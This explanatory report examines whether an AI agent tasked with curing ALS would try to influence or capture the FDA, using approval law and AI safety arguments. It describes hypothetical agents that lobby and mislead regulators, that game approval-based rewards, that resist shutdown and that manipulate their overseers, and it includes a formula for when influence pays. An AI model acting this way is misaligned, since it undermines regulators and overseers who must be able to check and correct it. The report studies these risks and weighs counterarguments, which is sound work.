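# Would an AI agent told to cure a disease try to influence drug regulators?

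## How a drug reaches patients and who can stop it

Nobody may sell a new medicine without a government's permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to give it by judging whether the drug is safe and effective. AI systems now help find new drugs, and some can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. If such a system were told to cure a disease, would it keep to the science or also try to influence the regulator? This is a question in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause harm, including by pursuing goals people give them.

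Suppose a research hospital tells an AI agent to find a cure for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The agent has a budget, an email account and contracts with outside laboratories. It finds a molecule that keeps sick mice walking, and patients who are willing to take it immediately. The agent cannot lawfully send them the molecule. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless the government has approved an application for it. The law makes an exception for research, on conditions that the FDA sets. Some seriously ill patients can get an unapproved drug outside a trial through expanded access, which needs the FDA's agreement. The Right to Try Act of 2018 removes the need for that agreement, but only for drugs that have completed a first human trial, so it doesn't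 cover this molecule, which has been tested only in mice.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this arrangement approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue. The testing and the veto reinforce each other. The FDA can set requirements for how companies run their trials largely because no company can sell a drug without its approval.

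### From the laboratory to the first volunteer

The FDA's *For Patients* pages divide the path into five steps: laboratory research, preclinical research (laboratory and animal tests of basic safety), clinical research in people, FDA review, and monitoring once the drug is on sale. The hospital can do the laboratory and animal work without an FDA permit, but the FDA may later refuse the finished application if an animal study essential to the safety case broke the federal rules on good laboratory practice and the applicant cannot justify the breach. *Refusal to approve an NDA*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), lists this among the grounds for refusing a new drug application (NDA).

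Before anyone takes the drug, a sponsor must file an investigational new drug application, or IND. The sponsor is whoever answers to the FDA for the drug, which here would be the hospital, since an AI system has no legal standing. The IND must describe the trial's design and the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and include enough data from earlier tests to judge the risk to volunteers. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, the trial may begin. Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* explains that an institutional review board, an independent ethics committee, must also approve the trial. Volunteers must give their consent in nearly all cases.

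The FDA can block or pause a trial by imposing a clinical hold. For a first human trial, the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* page lists grounds that include an unreasonable risk of injury, unqualified investigators and too little information to assess the risks. One example is a plan to dose all the volunteers at once, instead of staggering them, with a drug that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. During a hold on a new trial, no volunteer gets the drug. If the trial is already running, recruitment stops, and patients normally come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The sponsor responds to each deficiency in writing, and the FDA then has 30 days to decide whether the response is adequate. The FDA can also terminate an IND. The sponsor must then stop every trial conducted under it and recall or dispose of the unused supplies, according to the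 eCFR's *Termination* section.

In September, the FDA (2026) opened a pilot that pairs sponsors with research institutions and lets reviewers look at parts of an IND as they arrive, to try to settle problems before the 30-day review starts. The standards stay the same, and the FDA still decides whether a trial may proceed, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*.

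### Phases 1 to 3

Phase 1 trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases 2 and 3 test safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease. The pivotal trial, which the sponsor plans to use as its main proof that the drug works, is usually in phase 3. From phase 2 onwards, the FDA can also put a trial on hold if its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". This might apply to an ALS trial that is too short to detect a slower decline.

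Proving that a drug works is hard because ALS patients decline at very different speeds, some people feel better on any pill, and a doctor who hopes for success may score a patient generously. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA asks for trials that can separate the drug's effect from these influences. Trials usually do this with a control group, random assignment and blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug). The FDA also prefers trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of such an outcome, such as tumour size in place of survival in cancer.

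If a sponsor makes a reasonable written request, the FDA must meet with it to try to agree on the design and size of the pivotal trials. Once testing has begun, a written agreement can change only if both sides consent or the head of the reviewing division finds a substantial scientific issue that bears on safety or effectiveness. So if an agent wanted an easier trial design, the hospital could argue for one at an official meeting.

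### The application and the decision

If the trials succeed, the sponsor files a new drug application. The application contains full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's ingredients, the methods and facilities for making it, and the proposed label. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the sponsor a hearing, unless the two agree on a longer period.

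The applicant must show that a drug is safe and effective. The FDA must refuse a drug if the tests show that it is unsafe or don't settle whether it is safe. It must also refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA traditionally wanted two pivotal trials, although the law lets it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, and it often did so for rare diseases. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and a colleague announced that one pivotal trial would now be the normal requirement, as The Scientist reported. The FDA must also find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. For a disease such as ALS, it can consider the severity of the illness and the lack of alternatives.

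The eCFR lists twenty grounds for refusal, many of them about factories and labels and several about honesty. The FDA may refuse an application that contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or one that leaves out, without explanation, a study the applicant sponsored. It may also refuse if the applicant does not give inspectors an adequate chance to see the facilities and records.

Before deciding on an application, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, whose vote is not binding. The number of committee meetings fell by 65 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to The Scientist. If the FDA decides not to approve the drug, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter. The sponsor can then run more studies, give up, or ask for a hearing, and it can take a final refusal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The court must accept the FDA's findings of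 fact if substantial evidence supports them, so the sponsor has little room to reargue the science there.

### After approval, and outside the United States

Trials cannot reveal everything about a drug's safety, as Biotility's *Drug Development Overview* points out, so the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval. It collects reports of adverse events, inspects factories and can require further studies or a new label. It must withdraw approval, after offering a hearing, if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or if substantial evidence that it works is now lacking. The statute formally gives these powers to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who delegates most of them to the FDA. The Secretary can also suspend approval immediately if a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, and may not delegate that decision.

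A company has another reason to stay on good terms with the agency. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a company's profits depend heavily on future approvals of new molecules, and that a good reputation with the regulator can improve the odds of approval and shorten the wait.

This process only allows a drug to be sold in the United States. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses many new drugs, including treatments for diseases like ALS, and the European Commission decides whether to authorise them. Dozens of other national and regional regulators also require tests and can then refuse approval. An agent trying to cure ALS everywhere would have to deal with many of them.

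### Agents and instrumental subgoals

An AI agent is a system that, given a goal, chooses its own steps, carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account, and changes its plan based on the results. For example, an agent might use toxicity scores to choose a molecule, order a batch, read the laboratory's report and then order a different batch. A program that only produces the scores is not an agent, however good they are. In this report, a cure-seeking agent is an AI agent whose goal is to cure a disease. "Goal" means the outcome that the system's choices are steering towards, and doesn't imply that the system has feelings or wishes.

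An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues only because it helps reach another goal. For example, someone who wants to visit a sister in another city might buy a train ticket, but wouldn't need it if a friend offered a lift. In the ALS case, ordering mice and filing the IND are instrumental subgoals. FDA approval is one too, because approval does not itself cure anyone. Getting the FDA to require less evidence could be another, but whether a cure-seeking agent would pursue it is disputed.

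### Three kinds of regulatory influence

Regulatory influence is any effort to change a regulator's decisions or the rules it applies, from open comment to bribery. The term excludes good trial results, which also change the FDA's decisions, because the rules require them and including them would make the term cover everything a sponsor does. The relevant efforts fall into three groups: lobbying for a decision, shaping the trial rules, and capturing the agency.

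Lobbying means direct attempts to persuade officials or legislators. It is lawful in the United States, and lobbyists have to disclose part of it. Take the priority vouchers that the FDA began to offer in 2025 under its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which promise a review in one to two months. A drug can qualify by serving one of five national priorities, among them a "large unmet need", and that is a phrase with some give in it. If the hospital's representatives press the commissioner for a voucher, or ask a senator to do so, they are lobbying for a decision. The evidence standard stays where it was, and one drug gets a faster answer. (A bribe for the same voucher would aim at the same result by a crime.)

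Shaping the trial rules affects every later drug. Anyone may comment on an FDA guidance document, and companies do. When the FDA asked for views on an earlier draft about approval on a single trial, commenters split over whether animal data should count as confirmatory evidence, and industry wanted more detail on which data from ordinary medical care would count, according to Citeline's *Confirmatory Evidence*. In June 2026 the FDA issued its revised draft on evidence of effectiveness, which it said was partly a response to public comments. Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the new text as making one trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. Outsiders can't easily tell which comments, if any, influenced the agency. But a cure-seeking agent with one good trial and a lot of mouse data would have an obvious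 interest in how the final version treats animal evidence.

Capture concerns how an agency behaves over time. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler was thinking mostly of firms that use the state's power to raise their profits, above all by keeping out new rivals, whereas a cure-seeking agent would more likely want the FDA to approve drugs.

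Under the now-standard definition from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, gets regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that others could test and reject, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. Common usage is less strict. For instance, *The Cost of Capture* (2020), a brief from the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, describes corporate capture as a form of corruption in which industry has undue influence over policymakers.

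The strict test excludes claims like the one the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas made in 1990, that FDA regulation fell more heavily on small firms than on large ones. He had earlier called a similar pattern in workplace and environmental rules "predation". Carpenter and Moss object that such work infers far too much from statistical correlations, since large firms can gain from a rule they did nothing to obtain. A case that passed the test might be one in which makers of ALS drugs set out to fill the FDA's neurology division with sympathetic reviewers, and the division then approved their drugs for years on evidence that fell short of the statute. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture, calling it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if scrapping or replacing the regulation would be better for the public. Their contributors examined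 several agencies, including the FDA, and found capture far from complete in each.

A cure-seeking agent is not a regulated industry, but Carpenter and Moss allow that other interests, such as unions or activists, can capture an agency too. It is harder to judge whether the agent has worked against the public interest, because an agent that got the FDA to approve drugs on weaker evidence might argue that it had served the public. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one possible test of the public interest, which is the purposes Congress wrote into statutes. By that test, an agent that induced reviewers to disregard the substantial-evidence standard would be moving the FDA towards capture. The case is less clear if the agent openly persuaded Congress to lower the standard, because the law used to judge the agent would then have changed.

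## The case that an agent told to cure a disease would seek influence over the regulator

The ALS agent has a molecule and a budget, but it needs FDA approval to get the molecule to patients. It could spend money on better trials, to give the FDA good reason to approve the molecule, and on making the FDA easier to satisfy. Several writers on AI safety give reasons to expect a capable agent to do some of both. Hardly any of them had drug regulators in mind, so the argument has to draw on work they did for other purposes.

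### Chess robots and tax returns

The oldest part of the case comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals can still behave harmfully. He claimed that any sufficiently advanced system will have certain "drives", or tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a robot built to play chess. Nobody has given it a wish to survive, but it can't play chess while switched off. If it picks whatever actions lead to the most good chess, it will therefore try to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

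If an agent's goal is to get ALS patients treated, and an FDA refusal would leave them untreated, then the agent should try to prevent a refusal. Lobbying is one way to do that, but so is running a larger and better trial. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considered engineers who lock away a system's code to stop it from rewriting itself. He predicted that a truly intelligent system would treat such barriers as "problems to solve, something to work around", perhaps by building a second program to do what it could not do itself. He was talking about technical barriers, which differ from legal ones, but his reasoning applies to anything that stands between a system and its goal, including an FDA refusal.

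The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that some intermediate aims help with many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. Influence over governments is not among them. He adds that an observer can foresee that an agent will pursue the convergent aims, but "not the specific actions that the agent would take".

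Bostrom remarks in a footnote that filing a tax return may be a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want. An agent trying to cure a disease would have the same kind of reason to file an investigational new drug application with the FDA. Instrumental reasoning can therefore lead to obedience as easily as to resistance, depending on which better serves the agent's goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might promote human welfare for as long as that was the best way to get more digits, but if destroying humanity would yield more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". An agent that was honest with the FDA only because honesty was the easiest route to approval would be unreliable for the same reason, though with less at stake.

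Bostrom doubts that modest goals offer much protection against this sort of trouble. An agent told to make just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made them properly, as long as checking didn't use up anything it valued. An agent told to cure one disease, ALS, would have much more to do, because people keep developing the disease and a month's delay in approval is a month without treatment.

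### What Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares expressed the argument as a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), when both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent takes one action in every region. Some actions use up resources and some produce them. The agent's score is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and it always chooses the plan with the highest score. The agent is "indifferent" to a region if nothing that happens there can change its score.

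Suppose one of these regions is a quarry that the agent does not care about, and some way of working it returns everything the agent puts in, plus something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch" and compare it to making solar panels, which takes energy at first and returns it later. They prove three things about cheap lunches.

1. If the agent can work the quarry using only resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan includes taking something from the quarry. The extra resources can't hurt, because the agent is free not to use them. But there may be a tie, with another best plan that leaves the quarry alone.
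2. If the quarry's resources allow the agent to score higher elsewhere than it ever could without them, the tie disappears. Every best plan takes from the quarry.
3. The same can hold even if the agent cares about the quarry. Let u be the best score it could get elsewhere without the quarry's resources, and let Δu be the largest difference that the state of the quarry could make to its score. If the resources let it score more than u + Δu elsewhere, every best plan still takes from the quarry.

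Resources in this model can be anything that makes further actions possible, including things that aren't physical. One of the paper's examples is whatever an agent needs before it can travel to a distant region and act there, and FDA approval fits that description well. The FDA itself corresponds to the quarry, since the agent's score depends on patients and not on the independence of the agency's reviewers. If influence over the FDA returns at least as many resources as it uses, and the resulting approvals let the agent help more patients, then every best plan includes influencing the FDA.

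The paper never mentions regulators, and that application fits poorly with one of the model's assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. But an FDA that had become worse at its job might approve drugs that don't work, which would directly harm the patients the agent is trying to help.

In the model, agents also trade and cooperate, but only while this gets them more than force or other means would. Such an agent would negotiate a trial design at an official FDA meeting, but would stop relying on these meetings once it found something that worked better. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt other writers' suggestion that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because trade and collaboration are so useful.

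It is uncertain how far this result applies to real systems. The agent in the model always finds the best plan, which no real system can do, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can't show when a more limited agent would start to behave this way. They do expect that a sufficiently powerful system that roughly maximises a score would take a profitable route if it could find one. They think developers could avoid this by not building powerful agents that maximise anything, or by giving an agent a goal that reflects what people value about the regions it might exploit. They leave open whether anyone can design a highly capable machine that pursues "a simple goal (such as curing cancer)" with no incentive to amass resources or resist correction.

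### Two cancer examples

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Soares imagines giving a superintelligent system the task of discovering a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming the person. Nothing in that task rules out stealing resources, building robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people as test subjects. The system might work out that its makers didn't intend any of this, but that alone would not make it stop, because it could understand their intentions without sharing them.

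The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells a similar story. In the software company MindStudio's version, *Stuart Russell's Cancer Cure Thought Experiment*, an AI told to cure cancer might experiment on millions of people because that is the fastest path. Russell explains the reasoning in his essay *If We Succeed* (2022). People who give a machine a fixed objective will almost always leave out something they care about, and a capable machine may take "preemptive steps" to ensure that it achieves the objective as written. He defines a machine's power as its ability to achieve its objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". Those others would include the FDA, so an agent that made it harder for the FDA to refuse a drug would have gained power in this sense, although Russell doesn't apply the definition to drug regulators.

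Both examples involve a regulator without naming one, because experiments on kidnapped people would break the rules on consent and ethical review, and the FDA would order them to stop if it found out. But the machine ignores the regulator in both stories and doesn't try to influence it. Soares's system only has to discover a process, so it needs human bodies to test on but not permission to sell anything. A real agent whose task ended with a published molecule would also have little reason to care about final approval, though it might still care about the rules for trials. The instruction "cure ALS" is more naturally read as including treating patients, in which case approval matters a great deal.

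Taylor et al. (2016) give a milder example, in which researchers ask a machine-learning system to plan a search for a Parkinson's cure. The researchers might approve of a plan to rent computers and search widely among possible remedies, but might disapprove of one that filled the landscape with robotic laboratories and damaged the biosphere. Both plans acquire resources for the same cure. Ways of influencing a regulator also range from acceptable to unacceptable, from a public comment to a bribe. An agent whose only goal is to cure a disease has no reason to prefer the comment, except that a bribe may lead to prosecution.

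### Goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicts in *What failure looks like* (2019) that the pursuit of profit will eventually mean mostly "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". Companies are supposed to deliver value to consumers, but their success is measured by profit. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what people actually care about, because it will make trial and error far more powerful. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because there is no quick way to tell whether he has decided well.

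This prediction is about corporations in an economy full of AI and regulators of any kind, but it applies fairly easily to drugs. A regulator gives a yes or no on a definite date, whereas it can take years to learn whether ALS patients are living longer. If a developer trains an agent by rewarding it for approvals, the agent can earn the reward with a better drug or a more compliant reviewer, and training will favour whichever is easier to get. Over many attempts, the agent might learn which surrogate endpoints reviewers accept, how to word a summary of side effects, and when to ask for a meeting. Some of these habits would inform reviewers and others would work by misleading them, but the agent would get the same reward for an approval either way.

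The same behaviour can therefore arise in two ways. In Omohundro's account, the agent works out that a barrier stands in its way and plans around it. In Christiano's, training can reinforce manipulation even if nobody, including the agent, planned it.

The second half of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that seek influence more directly. Christiano argues that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, and that such a system would do well in training because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Early on it would make itself useful, perhaps by offering "apparently-reasonable policy recommendations" so that people consulted it more. All of this could be legal. An AI system whose comments on FDA guidance were so good that officials began to rely on it would fit this description. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking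 systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default.

Jonathan Stray, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, applies Christiano's warning to AI agents that companies use to make money. In the slides for *Risks of AI as Economic Agents*, Stray (2025) quotes the line about capturing regulators and predicts that profit-maximising agents with legal knowledge "will exploit loopholes and weak enforcement" unless people design and supervise them appropriately. He later asks whether there has ever been a truly profit-maximising corporation. That question is relevant to drug companies, whose employees may refuse to mislead a regulator even when doing so would increase profits. An agent without their scruples would follow the profit incentive more fully.

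The closest description of such an agent comes from a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which imagines an AI system called Agent-4. Its developers train it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. It comes to treat everything except its work as an annoying constraint, much like a chief executive who "complies with regulations only insofar as he must". The executive mostly obeys, cuts some corners, and hopes someone will eventually cut the red tape. Agent-4's work is AI research, and a scenario is evidence only of what its writers find plausible. But other details in the story are closer to the case of drug regulation. The company that built Agent-4 cultivates the White House because the executive branch is practically the only actor that can still stop it, and an earlier AI system advises the company on managing that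 relationship. A drug company could easily use an AI agent to manage its relationship with the FDA in the same way.

### The argument step by step

Of these writers, only Christiano and Stray predict the capture of regulators, and Stray takes the prediction from Christiano. *AI 2027* mentions regulations in a comparison. Omohundro, Bostrom, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the general reasoning but don't discuss regulators, and the two cancer examples only imply them. The argument below combines these sources and applies them to drugs.

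1. Apart from trials and a few exceptions, patients cannot lawfully get a new drug until a regulator approves it.
2. The agent's goal is for patients to get better, so a cure that never reaches them achieves little.
3. Anything that makes the approval of a working drug likelier or earlier therefore serves the goal.
4. Outsiders can affect a regulator's decisions and rules by means other than better evidence.
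5. The agent, or people acting for it, can use some of those means.
6. The agent places no value on leaving the regulator alone, or too little to outweigh the gain.
7. At least some of the agent's money and effort would do more for the goal if it went on influence than if it went on research.
8. So influence over the regulator is worth pursuing.

Step 1 is a matter of law. Step 2 depends on how people word the task and how the agent interprets it, as Soares's example shows. Steps 4 and 5 are easy to accept in a weak form, since companies already comment on FDA guidance. It is harder to say how much an outsider can change.

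Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" applies to step 6. The instruction "cure ALS" gives an agent no reason to respect the FDA's independence, so any such reason has to come from elsewhere, most likely its training. Much of the critics' case against the argument concerns this step. The third theorem suggests that a mild preference for respecting that independence might not be enough, since a large enough gain for patients would outweigh it.

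People often skip step 7, but the argument has to show that influence beats the alternatives. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates why with plane tickets. A $20,000 ticket will get you to San Francisco, but you may not buy it if somebody else is selling one for $400. Similarly, influence might help to cure ALS and still be a poor use of the agent's money. The article adds that narrow strategies are especially vulnerable to this objection. It is hard to think of a better plan than "acquire resources" that involves acquiring none, but easy to improve on "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes". Influencing a drug regulator is a fairly narrow strategy. It would be no use to a chess robot, though that matters little here because the argument concerns one goal, not most goals.

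### Influence against one more candidate

Instead of trying to influence the regulator, the agent could develop another drug. Suppose it has N candidates, each with probability p of being effective. An effective drug helps b patients a year for H years, until something better replaces it. Adding one more candidate costs the same as trying to influence the regulator, and the agent has enough money left for only one of them.

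The extra candidate works with probability p, and if it works it helps b patients a year for H years. Its expected gain is therefore

p b H.

The attempt at influence, perhaps a campaign for shorter trials, succeeds with probability q. If it succeeds, it brings every drug forward by D years. On average Np of the candidates are effective, and each of those helps b patients a year for D extra years. The expected gain is

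N p b q D.

(This assumes that the better treatment arrives on the same date either way, so that earlier approval adds years at the start without removing any at the end.) Influence is the better choice when N p b q D is greater than p b H. Since p and b appear on both sides they cancel, which leaves

N q D > H.

If an effective drug is useful for ten years, and influence has an even chance of bringing approval forward by one year, then H = 10, D = 1 and q = 0.5. Influence is then worth more than another candidate if the agent has more than 20 candidates. If p is 0.1 and b is 1,000, another candidate is worth 1,000 patient-years, the equivalent of helping 1,000 patients for one year each. Influence is worth 50 patient-years if the agent has one candidate, 1,000 if it has 20, and 2,000 if it has 40.

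These values are only illustrative, and changing them moves the threshold a good deal. It would fall to 10 candidates if influence brought drugs forward by two years, and rise to 200 if the chance of success were 5 percent. The threshold also depends on cost. A campaign as expensive as three candidates would need a pipeline of more than 60, but an agent can write a comment on draft guidance for almost nothing. If a comment cost a hundredth as much as a candidate and had an even chance of success, it would be worth writing for a single drug, but its chance is probably much lower. At half a percent, the threshold would be back at 20.

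A faster route to approval benefits every drug that takes it, so its value in the formula grows with N, the number of candidates the agent already has. A new candidate adds the same expected benefit whatever N is. The hospital's agent, with its one ALS molecule, would gain only a twentieth as much from influence as from a second molecule, while an agent with 50 candidates would gain two and a half times as much from influence as from another candidate. The size of the pipeline also affects which kind of influence is worth having, because easier trial rules or a captured agency become more valuable as the pipeline grows, but a priority voucher doesn't.

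The formula counts the patients helped by each drug separately, which makes sense if the candidates treat different diseases or different forms of one disease. But if the agent is looking for a single cure for everyone with ALS, a new candidate adds nothing once an earlier one has worked. The expected gain from a new candidate is therefore p b H multiplied by (1 − p)^N, the chance that all the others fail. Influence is worth b q D multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one succeeds. With p at 0.1 and the other values as before, influence becomes the better choice at 11 candidates instead of 21.

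In either version, the agent can reach the threshold just by doing its job, because each promising molecule it adds makes influence over the regulator more valuable. A developer who tested the agent on a handful of molecules might see it spend everything on chemistry and trials, and conclude that it would not try to influence the regulator. With a full pipeline, the same agent could have good reason to start lobbying, even though its goal had not changed.

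## The case that such a goal does not lead to seeking influence

An agent with fifty drug candidates may have a lot to gain from a faster FDA. Several philosophers accept that power is often useful, but deny that we can predict an agent's behaviour from that. They usually argue against the claim that advanced AI will take power from humanity, which is a much bigger matter than drug approval. Some of their objections apply well to the FDA case, while others barely apply.

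### Helping, wanting and pursuing

Bostrom argued that many agents are likely to pursue certain aims because those aims are useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

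In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects the same inference for a different reason. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what you would have to give up, the chance of success, the consequences of failure and the alternatives.

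Three claims about the ALS agent need separate support. Influence over the FDA would *help* if it made a cure likelier or earlier. The agent would *want* that influence if, after weighing everything it values, it preferred to have it by the means available. The agent would *pursue* it only if trying also looked worth the effort and risk. For example, Thorstad has a use for the money but doesn't want to get it by robbery, and Gallow would presumably be glad of the billion but doesn't pursue it.

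Even an agent that thought it worthwhile to try to influence regulators might not persist. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat goal persistence, meaning that a system works around obstacles instead of stopping at them, as separate from intelligence. A highly intelligent agent with little persistence might respond to an FDA refusal by telling the hospital and waiting for instructions. This is only partly reassuring, because a hospital choosing an agent to cure ALS would probably want a persistent one.

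### How much the theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that, in their model, an agent takes resources from any region where the gain is large enough. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies using their own illustration, the Bit Universe, in which each region contains bits. The agent can spoil a 1 in any region to get a unit of energy, then use it to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted total of 1s. It therefore spoils 1s in low-weight regions to create 1s in high-weight ones, which harms anyone living in the low-weight regions.

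But the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, and Thorstad sees no reason why they would give the human region a low weight. If they gave it a high weight, the same theorem implies that the agent would move resources towards people. Designers could also cap the agent's utility so that no gain counts for more than a fixed amount, make it averse to risk, or have it ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic. Applied to drugs, the theorem shows that an agent will exploit the FDA if its designers gave too little weight to the FDA's independence, but it does not show whether they would.

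Thorstad also objects to what he calls the wise fool problem. The agents in these models are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. An agent able to capture the FDA would need to understand officials, statutes and scandals, and it would be strange if it had no idea why capture is wrong. Soares's answer was that a system can understand its makers' intentions without sharing them. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation can separate, but he wants an argument that they will.

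The best reply is that developers train today's AI agents rather than specifying how much weight to give each value. A developer who intends to instil great respect for the regulator may instil only a little, especially if the training rewards approvals. Under the third theorem, a big enough gain would also outweigh any finite weight on that respect. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't settle what an agent would value, but they also don't show that its values would be good. Showing that would require evidence about trained systems.

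Thorstad's 2026 paper offers a little such evidence, in answer to Russell's cancer example. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, for the right moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to make the mistake Russell describes. However, one conversation is weak evidence, and the question was easy because the proposal was obviously monstrous. The exchange doesn't show whether the model would refuse to ask a senator to press for a shorter trial, which sounds like ordinary political work in Washington.

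This difference in scale limits how far Thorstad's argument applies here. He mainly disputes the claim that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He grants that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, and says he hopes to be paid every month. Commenting on an FDA guidance document is closer to that ordinary behavior than to disempowering humanity. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, observes that employees, firms and state contractors all answer to somebody who can stop them. They almost never try to remove that overseer, and instead lobby, capture regulators, withhold information and make themselves hard to replace.

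### Would caring about people be enough?

Thorstad's bank example suggests a simple safeguard: building an agent that cares about people as well as about curing ALS. Clark argues that this might not protect the regulator. He imagines an agent whose designers correctly specified human welfare as its goal. Such an agent can't wipe people out, because that would destroy what it values. But it could still manipulate the few people who can overrule it, and Clark counts regulators among them.

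Clark argues that if the agent adds up everybody's welfare, the harm it does by manipulating its overseers counts only in proportion to their share of the population. He puts the staff of every frontier AI laboratory and their regulators at roughly 20,000 people out of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 in a million. If the goal covers all of humanity, concern for those people's welfare would deter the agent only from manipulation that gained it less than a few millionths of what it was trying to achieve. The share would be much larger, at 2 percent, in a community of 10,000 overseen by 200 of its own members. The reviewers who would handle an ALS drug are a tiny fraction of the people whose welfare is at stake, so by this reasoning they would get very little protection.

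Clark attaches conditions to the result, and two of them fit drug regulation badly. The first is that the harm stays with the overseers. If a captured FDA leaves everyone who takes medicines worse off, the harm grows with the population and no longer looks small. The second is that the agent sees no value in having its mistakes corrected. An agent that isn't sure its molecule works benefits from a reviewer who might notice that it doesn't. Clark's reply is therefore most worrying for an agent that is certain of its drug and sees the review only as a delay. He also allows that an agent might treat manipulation as forbidden instead of as a harm to add to the total, in which case the small number of overseers makes no difference.

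### Goals in general and one goal in particular

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published another well-known theorem about which choices suit most goals. Suppose we assign rewards to outcomes, shuffle those rewards among the outcomes, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. At least as many favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. A switched-off agent has no options, so staying on suits most goals.

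Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent from such a count. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would describe a man who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to being that man. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to reassign the values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He also proposes replacing the model's single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. The same counting method would then imply that agents tend to go to Dreamland. So either designers have an easy way to make agents safe, or counting options is a poor way to predict behaviour.

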